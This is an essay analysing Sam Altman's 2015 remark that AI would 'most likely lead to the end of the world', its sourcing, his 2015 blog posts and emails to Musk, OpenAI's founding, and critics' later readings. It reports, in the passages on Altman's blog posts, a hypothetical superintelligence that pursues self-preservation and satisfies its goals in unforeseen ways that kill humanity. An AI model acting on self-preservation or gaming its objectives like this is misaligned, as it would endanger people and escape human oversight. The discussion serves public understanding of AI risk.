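# Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world"

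## What Altman said in June 2015 and how it is known

In June 2015 Sam Altman, an American technology investor, told a conference audience in San Francisco that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Matt Weinberger (2015), a reporter for the news site Business Insider, published the remark the same day in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm...*, an article mainly about a financial bubble. People still quote the remark because Altman went on to run OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and it looks like an industry leader admitting that AI will probably kill everyone. Critics find the part about great companies damning, while defenders take it as a sign that he was joking.

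In June 2015, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which invests small sums in a large number of very young companies and was an early backer of Airbnb and Dropbox. According to Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), he co-founded a company called Loopt, joined Y Combinator's first batch of startups in the summer of 2005, and turned to investing and advising after another firm, Green Dot, bought Loopt in 2012. OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, so Altman was commenting on AI as an investor and had no AI lab (a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models) to promote or defend.

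The danger he mentioned had only recently become a public subject. A few philosophers and computer scientists had long been interested in extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. In 2014 one of them, Nick Bostrom of Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) lists Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the prominent endorsers of Bostrom's book. A chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) shows how quickly interest grew. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a widely read warning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, started the next month. In January 2015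 it released an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave it $10 million to fund some of that research.

That letter was cautiously worded so that both people who took extinction risk seriously and people who thought the press was exaggerating it could sign, and some of each did. The accompanying research agenda stated only that few experts would confidently describe as negligible the probability that anyone would build machines that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. Altman, who had written about the danger on his blog earlier that year, went much further on stage when he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

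### The interview

Altman made the remark at Open Air, a conference that Airbnb, the home-rental company, held for engineers and outside developers. Zach Miners, who covered it for IDG News Service, reported about 800 attendees, up from 300 at the first one a year before. The conference focused on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. Airbnb launched a tool that used machine learning to suggest prices to hosts, and gave away some of the underlying code. Mike Curtis, the company's vice president of engineering, presented these products and interviewed Altman on stage.

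Altman made the remark on Thursday 4 June 2015, before about five in the afternoon in California. Weinberger wrote only that Altman was speaking "today", but the copy of the report on Business Insider's Indian site (2015) is time-stamped 05:39 on 5 June, India time, which was 17:09 on 4 June in California. Miners also dates the event to a Thursday. A news story that the blogger susanbradley170 (2015) reposted, *Airbnb Opens Data, Machine Learning Code*, is dated Thursday, June 4, 2015, and places Curtis on stage at the conference that morning.

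Weinberger was in the room, where he photographed the two men on stage, and his is the only eyewitness account in general use. His headline and opening paragraphs are about Altman's view that cheap government-backed credit had inflated every market in the country, and that people should therefore stop worrying about the comparatively small technology sector. The AI remark comes after that, first in a list of seven of what Weinberger called Altman's "most choice thoughts", under a label about the growing AI market. Later items cover why startups should ignore mockery and why it is a bad sign when co-founders fight during their Y Combinator interview.

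The list gives Altman's quotable sentences without the conversation that connected them. The labels are Weinberger's and may not match what Curtis asked, and the items may not be in the order of the conversation. Readers can only infer what Altman meant from the sentence itself and from his other remarks to Curtis, several of which are relevant.

### What else Altman told Curtis

Weinberger next reports Altman saying that if he were Barack Obama, he would "commit maybe $100 billion to R&D of AI safety initiatives". AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing catastrophes. In 2015 the field was tiny. Musk's $10 million was a large gift for it, and Altman was proposing ten thousand times as much. The "maybe" and the round number suggest that he made the figure up on the spot. Still, the proposal suggests that he did not see the end of the world purely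 as a joke.

Altman also said that he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research. Weinberger did not name the company, and its identity remains unclear. It cannot have been OpenAI, which was founded six months later. The investment is better evidence of what Altman thought than the $100 billion, because he had apparently spent actual money. Without the company's name or the amount, though, it is impossible to tell how much weight to give it.

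Altman also discussed nuclear power, to explain why people would rather live beside a coal plant than a nuclear one, even though the coal plant is more dangerous to its neighbours. He said people react more strongly to "theatrical extreme risk" than to "boring, slow, plodding risk". Lung disease from coal smoke is common, whereas a meltdown is dramatic but very unlikely. His criticism applies less well to fear of an AI apocalypse, which is also a theatrical risk, because he had just described an AI catastrophe as the likely outcome. The nuclear comparison is therefore weak evidence that he was mocking such fears when he brought up the end of the world. He could consistently believe that people overrate improbable dramatic dangers and that an AI catastrophe is probable.

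Another item on the list is harder to reconcile with a literal reading. Altman attributed Y Combinator's success to its "infinite time horizon". He said it held four or five investments in nuclear power and could wait the two or three decades that the market for clean power would need to mature. Someone who expected AI to destroy the world within a few years would have little reason to make such investments. Altman may have thought the end was many decades away, or he may have believed in the danger without letting it affect his business decisions, as people often do with remote risks. He may also have been speaking loosely. He gave no date, and "in the meantime" could mean any length of time.

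### Two wordings

The remark circulates in two versions. The short wording is the one Weinberger printed in June 2015. The long wording appears in articles from about a decade later, among them Amanda Caswell's piece for Tom's Guide, *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, and a "quote of the day" feature, TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world*. TechRadar printed the short wording in its headline and the long one in the text below, with no comment on the difference. (Caswell's text leaves out the word "that" after "I think", and her headline drops some of the hedges too.)

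| Part of the remark | Short wording | Long wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | none | "I think that" |
| Likelihood | "will probably most likely" | "will probably, most likely, sort of" |
| Outcome | "lead to the end of the world" | the same |
| Turn | "but in the meantime" | the same words, starting a new sentence |
| Companies | "there'll be great companies" | "there will be great companies" |
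| Ending | none | "created with serious machine learning" |

The extra hedges in the long wording change the remark's tone more than its content. "I think that" marks it as an opinion, which any statement about the distant future is anyway. Both versions include "probably" and "most likely", each of which puts the chance above one half. "Sort of" is the only real addition, and its purpose is unclear. Altman may have been softening the likelihood or the outcome, or just filling a pause, but none of these readings turns "most likely" into "unlikely". A listener who heard the long wording would probably have thought him less sure of himself, or less solemn, than a reader of the short one would.

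In both versions, all the hedging is on the end of the world. Altman stated the part about companies flatly.

The ending matters more, because without it the great companies could be any companies, and Altman sounds flippant, as if he were saying that everyone will die but business will be good until then. With "created with serious machine learning" on the end, the companies are the ones that use the technology, and Altman is giving an investor's answer about AI startups to an engineering executive whose company had just released machine-learning software. This fits Weinberger's label about the AI market, which might also explain why his version lacks the ending, since readers who had seen the label already knew which companies Altman meant. Altman seems to have sincerely believed the business half of the remark, and to have kept believing it. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's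 *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he told Stanford students in 2024 that AI had made it probably the best time to start a company since at least the internet, and that "the greatest companies get created at times like this".

The long wording is probably closer to what Altman actually said. A reporter typing during a live interview can easily miss a "sort of", and it is hard to see why anyone would add one years later. It counts slightly against this that Weinberger left a stray "like" in Altman's sentence about nuclear power, so he was not removing every verbal tic. But he may have just missed some words. Both versions have the end of the world as the likely outcome and the companies coming first, which are the parts people argue about.

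Altman does not explain what he meant by "the end of the world" in either version. People who quote the remark usually take it as an estimate of extinction risk, which is a reasonable guess given what he had been writing that year. But the phrase can also mean the collapse of civilisation or the end of life as people know it, and Altman did not mention extinction or give a percentage.

### The recording and the tone

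Caswell's article has a YouTube video embedded just above her account of when Altman made the remark. This suggests that the long wording comes from a recording, which would explain its untidiness. However, she does not transcribe the exchange, and the original recording of the whole interview does not seem to be in circulation. What Curtis asked, Altman's tone when he answered and whether anybody laughed are unknown.

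Later writers have described the tone of the remark. Rachel Shin (2023), in Fortune, judged that it was "at least partially in jest". TechRadar's writer described Altman as joking, and Caswell described him as "speaking informally". All three were writing eight years or more after the event. Weinberger, who was there, did not call the remark a joke or mention laughter. He wrote that Altman "was on fire" and that some of his ideas might sound "a little bit out there", which fits a joke about as well as a serious warning. His silence is weak evidence that Altman was serious, because reporters often leave laughter out of a list of quotations.

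The strongest evidence that Altman was joking is the structure of the sentence, which moves from a string of qualifiers to the end of the world and then to something as ordinary as good companies. People deliver dry jokes this way, and from the text alone it seems likely that Altman expected a laugh. But people also joke about things they believe, and Altman, who followed the line with a call for $100 billion of safety spending, did not obviously disown it.

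### The first reuse

The earliest known reuse of the remark came two days later, on 6 June 2015, in a short post by Jesse Galef (2015) for the Future of Life Institute, which works on extinction risk. The post, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reproduces Weinberger's photograph and two of his items, the remark and the $100 billion. Galef had no separate account of the interview.

Galef introduced the quotations as Altman's concerns about "AI value alignment", the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human ones. Weinberger's report does not contain that term, so Galef was putting Altman's remarks into the field's vocabulary. Galef added that Altman "didn't pull any punches", and showed no sign of taking the line as a joke or being offended by the part about companies. The institute was then running the grant programme that Musk had funded, and Galef calculated that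 $100 billion would be four orders of magnitude larger. Galef wrote that if the institute were a political campaign group, it might be time to run advertisements for Altman as president.

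## What Altman wrote and did about AI risk in 2015

About three months before he spoke at Open Air, Altman explained in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, why people should be afraid of AI. In part 2, he set out what governments should do about it. The *Complaint* (2024) in Elon Musk's first lawsuit over OpenAI dates part 1 to 25 February 2015 and part 2 to early March. Altman had planned to write only about government action, but after a few people read his drafts, he decided he had to explain the danger first. He especially thanked one of these readers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI lab Anthropic.

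### Why he was afraid

Altman called the development of superintelligence, which he termed "superhuman machine intelligence", "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other threats were "more certain to happen", such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. But he thought a virus would probably leave some survivors, while a superintelligence might kill everyone.

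Altman thought a superintelligence was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than out of malice. He argued that for most goals, a machine could use resources that humans are using, and that a machine trying to preserve itself might do better with no humans around. He compared this to the way people wash bacteria off their hands because they want to be rid of them, without bearing them any ill will.

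He then explained how a machine might come to have such a goal. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a measure of success that the program tries to maximize. Altman expected somebody to eventually try the function "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody did, he thought survival would be a useful step towards many other goals. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted. A developer could therefore pick a harmless-looking goal and still get a lethal result.

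This is a reasonable argument that a superintelligence could kill everyone without malice, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. The likelihood also depends on how hard it is to give a machine goals that protect people. Altman wrote in part 2 only that nobody yet knew how to do it.

He also thought there might be little warning. He called progress in machine intelligence a "double exponential function", because programmers and faster computers improve AI at an exponential rate, and self-improving software will improve itself at an exponential rate too. He used the term loosely. If the two effects simply multiply, the result is an ordinary exponential with a higher growth rate, since e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t). In a true double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which might happen if each improvement made the software better at finding the next one. In either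 case, progress could look slow for years and then, in Altman's words, "all of a sudden go vertical", though he said it might instead be so gradual that people would barely notice.

Altman also expected surprises because nobody understood intelligence well enough to know how close machines were to it. Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but can do far more, so a small change may matter a great deal. Creativity might come from a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which case researchers might be "one algorithm away". People also tended to stop counting a skill as intelligence once a program had mastered it, as happened with chess, and so underrated how far the field had come. Altman conceded that forty years of work had brought little progress on learning and creativity. He found it hard to form a strong opinion on whether superintelligence was ten or a hundred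 years off, but in part 2 he guessed "probably still decades away". That guess fits the patience about nuclear power he showed on stage in June.

### What he wanted governments to do

In part 2 Altman asked the US and all other governments to regulate the development of superintelligence, although he generally thought governments over-regulated technology. A new agency would look for groups that were training or using significant machine intelligence, and companies would periodically show it what their systems could do. Beyond a certain level of capability, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, get a human to approve each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code. The first superintelligence would have to follow rules against harming humanity, and detect any others under development without acting against them. Governments would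 fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research. (The $100 billion he suggested to Curtis looks like a specific amount for this funding.) Altman thought the question of how people and machines would live together in the long run could wait.

Altman expected the safeguards to prevent accidental errors and little else. He wanted rules that caused "minimal drag on innovation" and would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He did not propose to stop anyone from building superintelligence. So in March he was already more interested in who would build it first than in whether anyone should build it.

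### "Greatest threat" and "most likely"

The posts make it hard to believe the remark was only a joke. Altman had written thousands of words on the subject and called for regulation of the industry he invested in, though he had no obvious commercial reason to want it. The posts also make it more likely that he meant extinction by "the end of the world", since he had written about machines that could "kill us all".

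Calling superintelligence the "greatest threat" ranks it against other dangers, but doesn't imply that the chance of disaster is above one half, as "most likely" does in the remark. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and every other threat had less than a 1% chance, AI would be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but humanity would very probably survive it.

Altman came closest to the remark's odds near the end of part 2, where he wrote that superintelligence had an obvious upside but that this was "not the default case". The natural reading is that things will go badly unless people act, which leaves open how likely they are to act. He had also written in part 1 that surviving superintelligence "may not be possible". One of his favourite explanations for the apparent absence of aliens was that biological life always ends up building machines that wipe it out. Someone who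 wrote all this could easily have thought that AI had a more than even chance of ending the world. But he did not write that, and taking the remark literally requires quite a lot of pessimism. The chance that AI ends the world is the chance that someone builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. If the first chance is 90%, the second has to be above about 56% for the product to exceed one half. The posts are good evidence that Altman was sincerely worried, but weak evidence that he would have defended "most likely" if Curtis had pressed him.

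### The email to Musk

Altman had no AI lab when he made the remark, but he was trying to start one. In March 2015, according to the *Complaint*, he had asked Musk to help him write an open letter to the US government about AI. On 25 May, ten days before Open Air, he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was "possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, one of the leading AI labs, the year before. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the fifty or so best people. Under his proposal, a nonprofit of some kind would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project worked, and the project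 would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

The email's date and wording are well established. Habryka (2024), in *OpenAI Email Archives*, compiled the messages released in Musk's litigation and checked each one for accuracy, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* gives the same text and time. Musk's lawyers left out the word "anyway" when they quoted the email in the Complaint and the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). That word expresses much of Altman's reasoning, since it implies that AI would arrive whether or not he built it.

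In the email, Altman does not mention extinction or explain what was wrong with Google. He was more explicit in a fuller plan he sent Musk on 24 June, twenty days after the remark. In Habryka's transcript, the new lab's mission is to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the version of the future "that seems the safest". He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also proposed holding back the letter on regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

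Musk later came to see these messages as a trick. His lawyers alleged in the *Second Amended Complaint* that Altman had "feigned altruism" to get free start-up money from Musk and to attract top scientists. If they are right, the remark is also suspect, because Altman made it in public while he was courting Musk, who was famous for fearing AI. The timing gives Altman a motive, but he had published part 1 before the approach to Musk that the lawyers describe, and a quip about great companies would be an odd way to win over someone who thought AI might wipe out humanity. No court has settled the question. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and so did not rule on the merits.

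### The founding of OpenAI

By November the plan was to form a nonprofit company. Altman told Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". In emails that OpenAI later published, Musk doubted the structure and suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside would probably be better. He also wanted a much bigger budget than the $100 million then under discussion, because he thought that figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

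The founders filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. It hoped to become a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The announcement contains only a mild version of Altman's fears from February, in a remark that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Greg Brockman, who ran the technology, and Ilya Sutskever, who ran the research, signed the announcement, so it is only indirect evidence of what Altman thought.

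One phrase in OpenAI's announcement has since changed. *OpenAI Announced* (2015), by Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, quoted it on the day as saying that OpenAI wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words, but OpenAI's website now has only "as possible". The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter wording in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on 17 December, so OpenAI may have made the cut within a week, unless Alexander trimmed the line himself.

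### Why someone afraid of AI might build it

Altman's emails and posts suggest why he decided to build AI despite fearing it. He seems to have reasoned that someone would build superintelligence anyway, and that what happened with the first one mattered enormously, so it was better for a careful group to get there first. This argument also holds only if the new lab is more careful than the rival it would beat, stays that way under competition, and has a real chance of winning. The lab must also not make the race so much faster or more reckless that the harm outweighs the benefit.

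Let g be the chance of catastrophe if Google builds advanced AI first, c the chance if the new, more careful lab does, and w the chance that the new lab wins. Without the new lab, the risk is g. With it, the risk is (1 − w)g + wc + r, where r is the extra danger from a faster race. Starting the lab therefore reduces the risk only if w(g − c) is greater than r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 60%, c is 40% and w is 25%. The new lab then lowers the risk by five percentage points, to 55%, if the race adds no danger, but raises it if the race adds more than five points.

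On these numbers, someone could believe that AI will probably end the world and still have good reason to start an AI lab, because the argument depends on how much the risk differs between builders, not on how high it is overall. Founding OpenAI therefore does not show that Altman was insincere in June, nor that he was sincere, since people who think AI is safe also start AI companies.

Critics usually attack the last premise, that the newcomer will not speed up the race much. Alexander imagined a contest between a careful developer, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and a careless one, who gains time by skipping the tests. The careful developer's best hope was that all the top researchers would join it. But OpenAI planned to publish its work, so the careless developer could copy the careful one's discoveries and switch on an AI first. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made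 sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, but he thought it dangerous if progress was sudden, which Altman had considered a real possibility in February.

Altman answered publicly in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes. He said that "many, many AIs" would restrain the occasional bad actor, and that the real danger was a single AI far more powerful than anything else. This defense works against a malicious person or a Google with too much power. It does much less against the indifferent machine described in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which would be no safer with many owners if none of them could control it.

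Sutskever gave a better answer on openness in January 2016, after Musk forwarded him a similar complaint. According to Habryka's transcript, he wrote that as researchers got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". Being less open reduces the danger that careless people will copy OpenAI's work, but a secretive lab can still make its rivals hurry. The usual reply is that they were already hurrying, so one more lab would change little. Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was intensifying, and wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who saw no better way to get any safety work done.

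If Google was already going as fast as it could, r is close to zero and the argument holds up well. But on the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Competing for the same few researchers does not by itself bring superintelligence closer, but it suggests that DeepMind saw OpenAI as a serious rival. This is a problem for the argument, because a lab with a good chance of beating Google could also make Google speed up.

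## How critics began to use the remark after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Altman quickly became the best-known person in AI. Kelly wrote in the CNN article *Sam Altman warns AI could kill us all* that Altman had "emerged overnight as the poster child" for the new tools. People who wanted to know what he thought about the dangers could search years of interviews and posts, and the remark was short, alarming and easy to find. It also sounded worse than it had in 2015, when Altman was an investor talking about an industry he was watching. By 2023 he was the head of OpenAI, and readers heard him as talking about his own product.

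### What Altman was saying in 2023

On 12 January 2023 Altman spoke at a venture-capital event in San Francisco. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) reports that he said the good case for AI was so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it", and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". Shin later quoted him as calling this "the bad case", which is closer to what he said. The difference matters a little, because a bad case set against a good one sounds like a real possibility, whereas a worst case can be extremely unlikely. Altman gave no odds, and added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse.

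A month later Altman predicted on Twitter that AI would be the greatest force ever for economic empowerment and "a lot of people getting rich". Fortune (2023) contrasted this with the "lights out" line. As in 2015, Altman was talking about both catastrophe and wealth, but now in separate statements.

On 30 May he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The statement is much weaker than the remark, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could agree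 with it.

In November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, Altman told an interviewer that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" and that the world was heading for its best period ever. This fits with his "lights out" comment, since he had never called that outcome likely, but it conflicts with a literal reading of the 2015 remark. Either he had changed his mind since 2015 or he had not quite meant one of the two statements.

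### Fortune's list and a look-alike in Futurism

Fortune published Shin's article on 8 June 2023, nine days after the Statement on AI Risk, and billed it in the headline as fifteen quotations charting Altman's "descent into sleepless panic". Shin opened with the short wording of the remark and called it at least partly a joke, but added that Altman "often expresses real worry" about what his company makes.

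The remark is not one of the fifteen quotations, and Shin wrote only that Altman "once said" it, so a reader could easily have taken it for a recent comment. It is the most pessimistic line in the article, but it is about eight years older than most of the others, which undercuts the story of growing alarm. Only two of the fifteen, "lights out" and the Statement on AI Risk, are explicitly about everybody dying. The rest are mostly about things like disinformation, lost jobs, cyberattacks and chatbots that make things up.

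Another 2023 article, Tangermann's *OpenAI CEO Predicted AI Would Either End the World*, on the technology site Futurism, is about what Altman told the New York Times in 2019. Its headline, which continues "or Make Tons of Money", makes it look as if it is about the 2015 remark, but the article does not mention the 2015 conference. *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried*, the newspaper's 2023 profile of Altman, excerpted in the blog post *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview*, describes him in 2019 as expecting enormous prosperity from AI while also worrying about the harm it might do. Those are two ways the future might go, whereas in the 2015 remark the companies come first and then the world ends.

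Tangermann thought Altman sometimes seemed to predict danger "when he needs to build hype" and safety when he needed to calm people down, an accusation critics also make about the remark. Kelly Sims, a board adviser to OpenAI, had told the Times that in a single conversation Altman "is both sides of the debate club". Sims's comment suggests a less sinister explanation, that Altman argues with himself out loud and reporters quote whichever side they need.

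### A grave risk taken for profit

Critics who find the remark damning usually infer that Altman knowingly accepts a grave risk to everyone for the sake of profit. This inference requires that he believed AI would probably end the world, thought great companies were worth having anyway, and acted on this by building one. He did build one, but he was speaking so loosely that it is doubtful he believed the end of the world was likely.

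The claim that Altman thought the companies were worth the end of the world has the least support. "In the meantime" only means that the companies would come before the end. Altman was not a detached observer, since he invested in startups for a living, but he did not say that the companies would make up for it.

Money also seems a poor explanation for what he did later. Tangermann noted that Altman reportedly had no direct stake in OpenAI's financial success and was rich before he ran it. Paul Graham, his longtime mentor, told the Times that Altman "likes power". Altman pointed to the benefits for everyone else. In an exchange quoted in The New Atlantis, Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News asked him why he would release something that might kill everyone. He asked whether Jarvis would stop AI if that meant giving up on curing all diseases. When Jarvis asked whether he would press a button to stop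 AI if there were a 5% chance of it ending the world, he replied, "I would push a button to slow it down."

Someone who might be killed by AI may not much care whether Altman is building it to make money, gain power or cure cancer. So critics can drop the claim that he is motivated by profit and still accuse him of exposing everyone to a grave risk for something he values. I think this charge is stronger, but critics hardly need the 2015 remark to make it, because Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk and went on building AI. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, accused the signatories of hypocrisy and pointed out that Altman had recently talked about leaving the European market over proposed transparency rules. Altman's best defence is still the one from his 2015 emails, that someone else would build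 AI anyway.

### Doom as advertising

Other critics infer that Altman talks about the end of the world to advertise. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which she wrote for Techdirt in the spring of 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that powerful technology attracts customers, investors and job applicants, and that a technology that might destroy the world must be very powerful. She concludes that Altman spreads fear because it helps OpenAI. She quotes Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who argued that a company selling "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring off customers. She also compares the alarm about AI to that about political manipulation on Facebook, which may have helped Facebook by convincing advertisers that it could persuade anyone of anything.

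Several writers made similar arguments that year. Futurism thought Altman was protecting his financial interests and would talk about risk if that raised his profile. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared AI leaders to people shouting "hold me back!" before a fight they don't intend to have. Rushkoff also said, "They mean well. Most of them." In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), the editor Scott Rosenberg argued more mildly that believing AI will either save or destroy humanity is self-serving, because it puts the believers' work at the centre of the universe.

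OpenAI benefits from fear, but that does not show that Altman spreads it for that reason. Hinton and Bengio signed the same statement and were not selling a chatbot. The best test would be whether Altman said such things when he had nothing to gain, and the remark comes close to that. In June 2015, the lab he was planning had no product, customers or name. He might have wanted to make AI startups sound exciting, though saying that AI would probably end the world is an odd way to do that. The advertising theory fits his 2023 statements much better than it fits the 2015 remark, which Weiss-Blatt did not use.

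One of her examples even counts against her. In 2016 Altman said that he tried not to think too much about the ways the world might end, but that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to. Gathering these takes money and effort, which suggests that he did worry about disasters. It is weaker evidence that he worried about AI in particular, because gas masks and antibiotics are for attacks and epidemics and would not be much use against a superintelligence.

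Critics sometimes accuse Altman both of gambling with everyone's lives and of making up the danger to sell software. These charges conflict, because someone who made up the danger isn't knowingly gambling with lives. A critic can consistently claim that Altman sincerely believed in the danger and also found it useful.

### Sincere fear

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI and capitalism, reached the opposite conclusion from those who saw talk of extinction as advertising. In December 2024 he reviewed technology executives' statements on extinction risk to test the idea that it was a Big Tech conspiracy. He reasoned that if such talk served the industry's interests, its richest companies would be the most eager to spread it.

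Lovely found that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, as had Elon Musk, who by then ran the AI lab xAI. Musk was the only current head of a giant technology firm to say so explicitly. Most of the others dismissed the danger or avoided the question.

| Executive | Company | What Lovely found |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, even soon |
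| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | in 2016, called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | in 2018, called the idea of a murderous AI overlord "overhyped" |
| Tim Cook | Apple | in 2023, called for regulation when asked about extinction, but did not answer the question |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it |
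| Sundar Pichai | Google | in 2023, named humanity losing control of AI as the downside |

There were exceptions lower down, such as Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the Statement on AI Risk. Lovely also repeated a report that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want politicians to think Facebook's AI work was dangerous. If the report is right, the head of at least one giant company thought fear of AI was bad for business.

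This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it doesn't show much about Altman. Microsoft and Apple already had customers and a lot to lose from regulation. OpenAI began with no products or revenue, and needed to persuade a small number of researchers and donors that its work was the most important in the world. Fear of AI could have helped OpenAI do that, even if it was a nuisance to Microsoft.

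As evidence, Lovely pointed out that Altman's own warnings had softened as OpenAI grew. Lovely traced the change from the 2015 posts and the remark, through the comment of November 2023, to Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, which did not mention extinction. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported that Altman predicted "massive prosperity" in the essay and a future too bright to describe. The only specific downside Lovely found in it was disruption to the job market. By then, Amodei had also begun to sound more optimistic.

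Lovely blamed the softening on pressure from investors, lawyers and above all regulators. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all just opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. If executives play down a danger once they have more to lose by admitting it, their earlier statements are probably closer to what they think. An employee at one of the AI labs, who had discussed this privately with the people concerned, told Lovely that the worry was usually genuine. But Lovely accepted that the executives might have changed their minds as they watched AI develop, in which case the softening would not be evidence of pressure.

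A commenter replied that Altman's record also fit a cynical explanation: he could have played up the risk of extinction to win funding and support for OpenAI, then played it down once ignoring safety became more advantageous. The commenter doubted that this was true of most people who warn about AI, but thought it had happened at least once. Lovely largely agreed, and said that OpenAI had probably gained more than anyone from the hype. But he still guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015, a year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.

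Both sides may be right, since a founder can be frightened of something and then discover that talking about it helps him hire. That Altman softened his warnings doesn't settle the matter, because he could have done so if he was frightened but under pressure, had honestly become more hopeful, or was a cynic. What he wrote before OpenAI existed is better evidence that he was sincere.

### How much one line can show

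Suppose that Altman was either a reckless founder, who didn't much mind the danger, or a worried one, who did. How much the remark should shift the odds between the two depends on how much more likely one kind of founder is to say such a thing than the other. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

If a reckless founder would make such a joke in an interview 20% of the time and a worried one 15% of the time (both numbers are invented), someone who started with even odds that Altman was reckless should move to 4 to 3, or from 50% to about 57%. To reach 9 to 1, the worried founder would have to make the joke only about 2% of the time. That seems much too low, since people often joke about what frightens them.

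This calculation also overstates the remark's value as evidence, because nobody picked the interview at random. Altman has said many thousands of things in public, and people pass on the most striking ones. If the invented figures apply to each interview separately, a reckless founder has a 99% chance of making at least one such joke over twenty interviews and a worried founder has a 96% chance, so finding one barely changes the odds. People also choose which parts of an interview to quote. Galef quoted the remark together with Altman's $100 billion proposal, but Shin quoted it alone, and on its own it sounds much more reckless.

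Critics can reply that the remark is much stronger evidence of Altman's views than his prepared statements, because he was chatting on stage and had no AI company yet to protect. This is a good reason to give it more weight than a press release from 2024. But the remark did not reveal a fear that he otherwise hid, since his prepared writing from early 2015 was just as gloomy. It adds only a breezy tone, which one would expect from a joke.

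### From Altman to AI labs in general

Lovely had already used the remark to make a broader point about AI developers in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, his January 2024 cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. In a passage reprinted in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete, he called it bizarre that many of the people advancing AI thought there was a significant chance of it causing the apocalypse. He cited Altman's remark and a 2022 survey in which nearly half of the machine-learning researchers surveyed put at least a 10% chance on advanced AI causing human extinction or some similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

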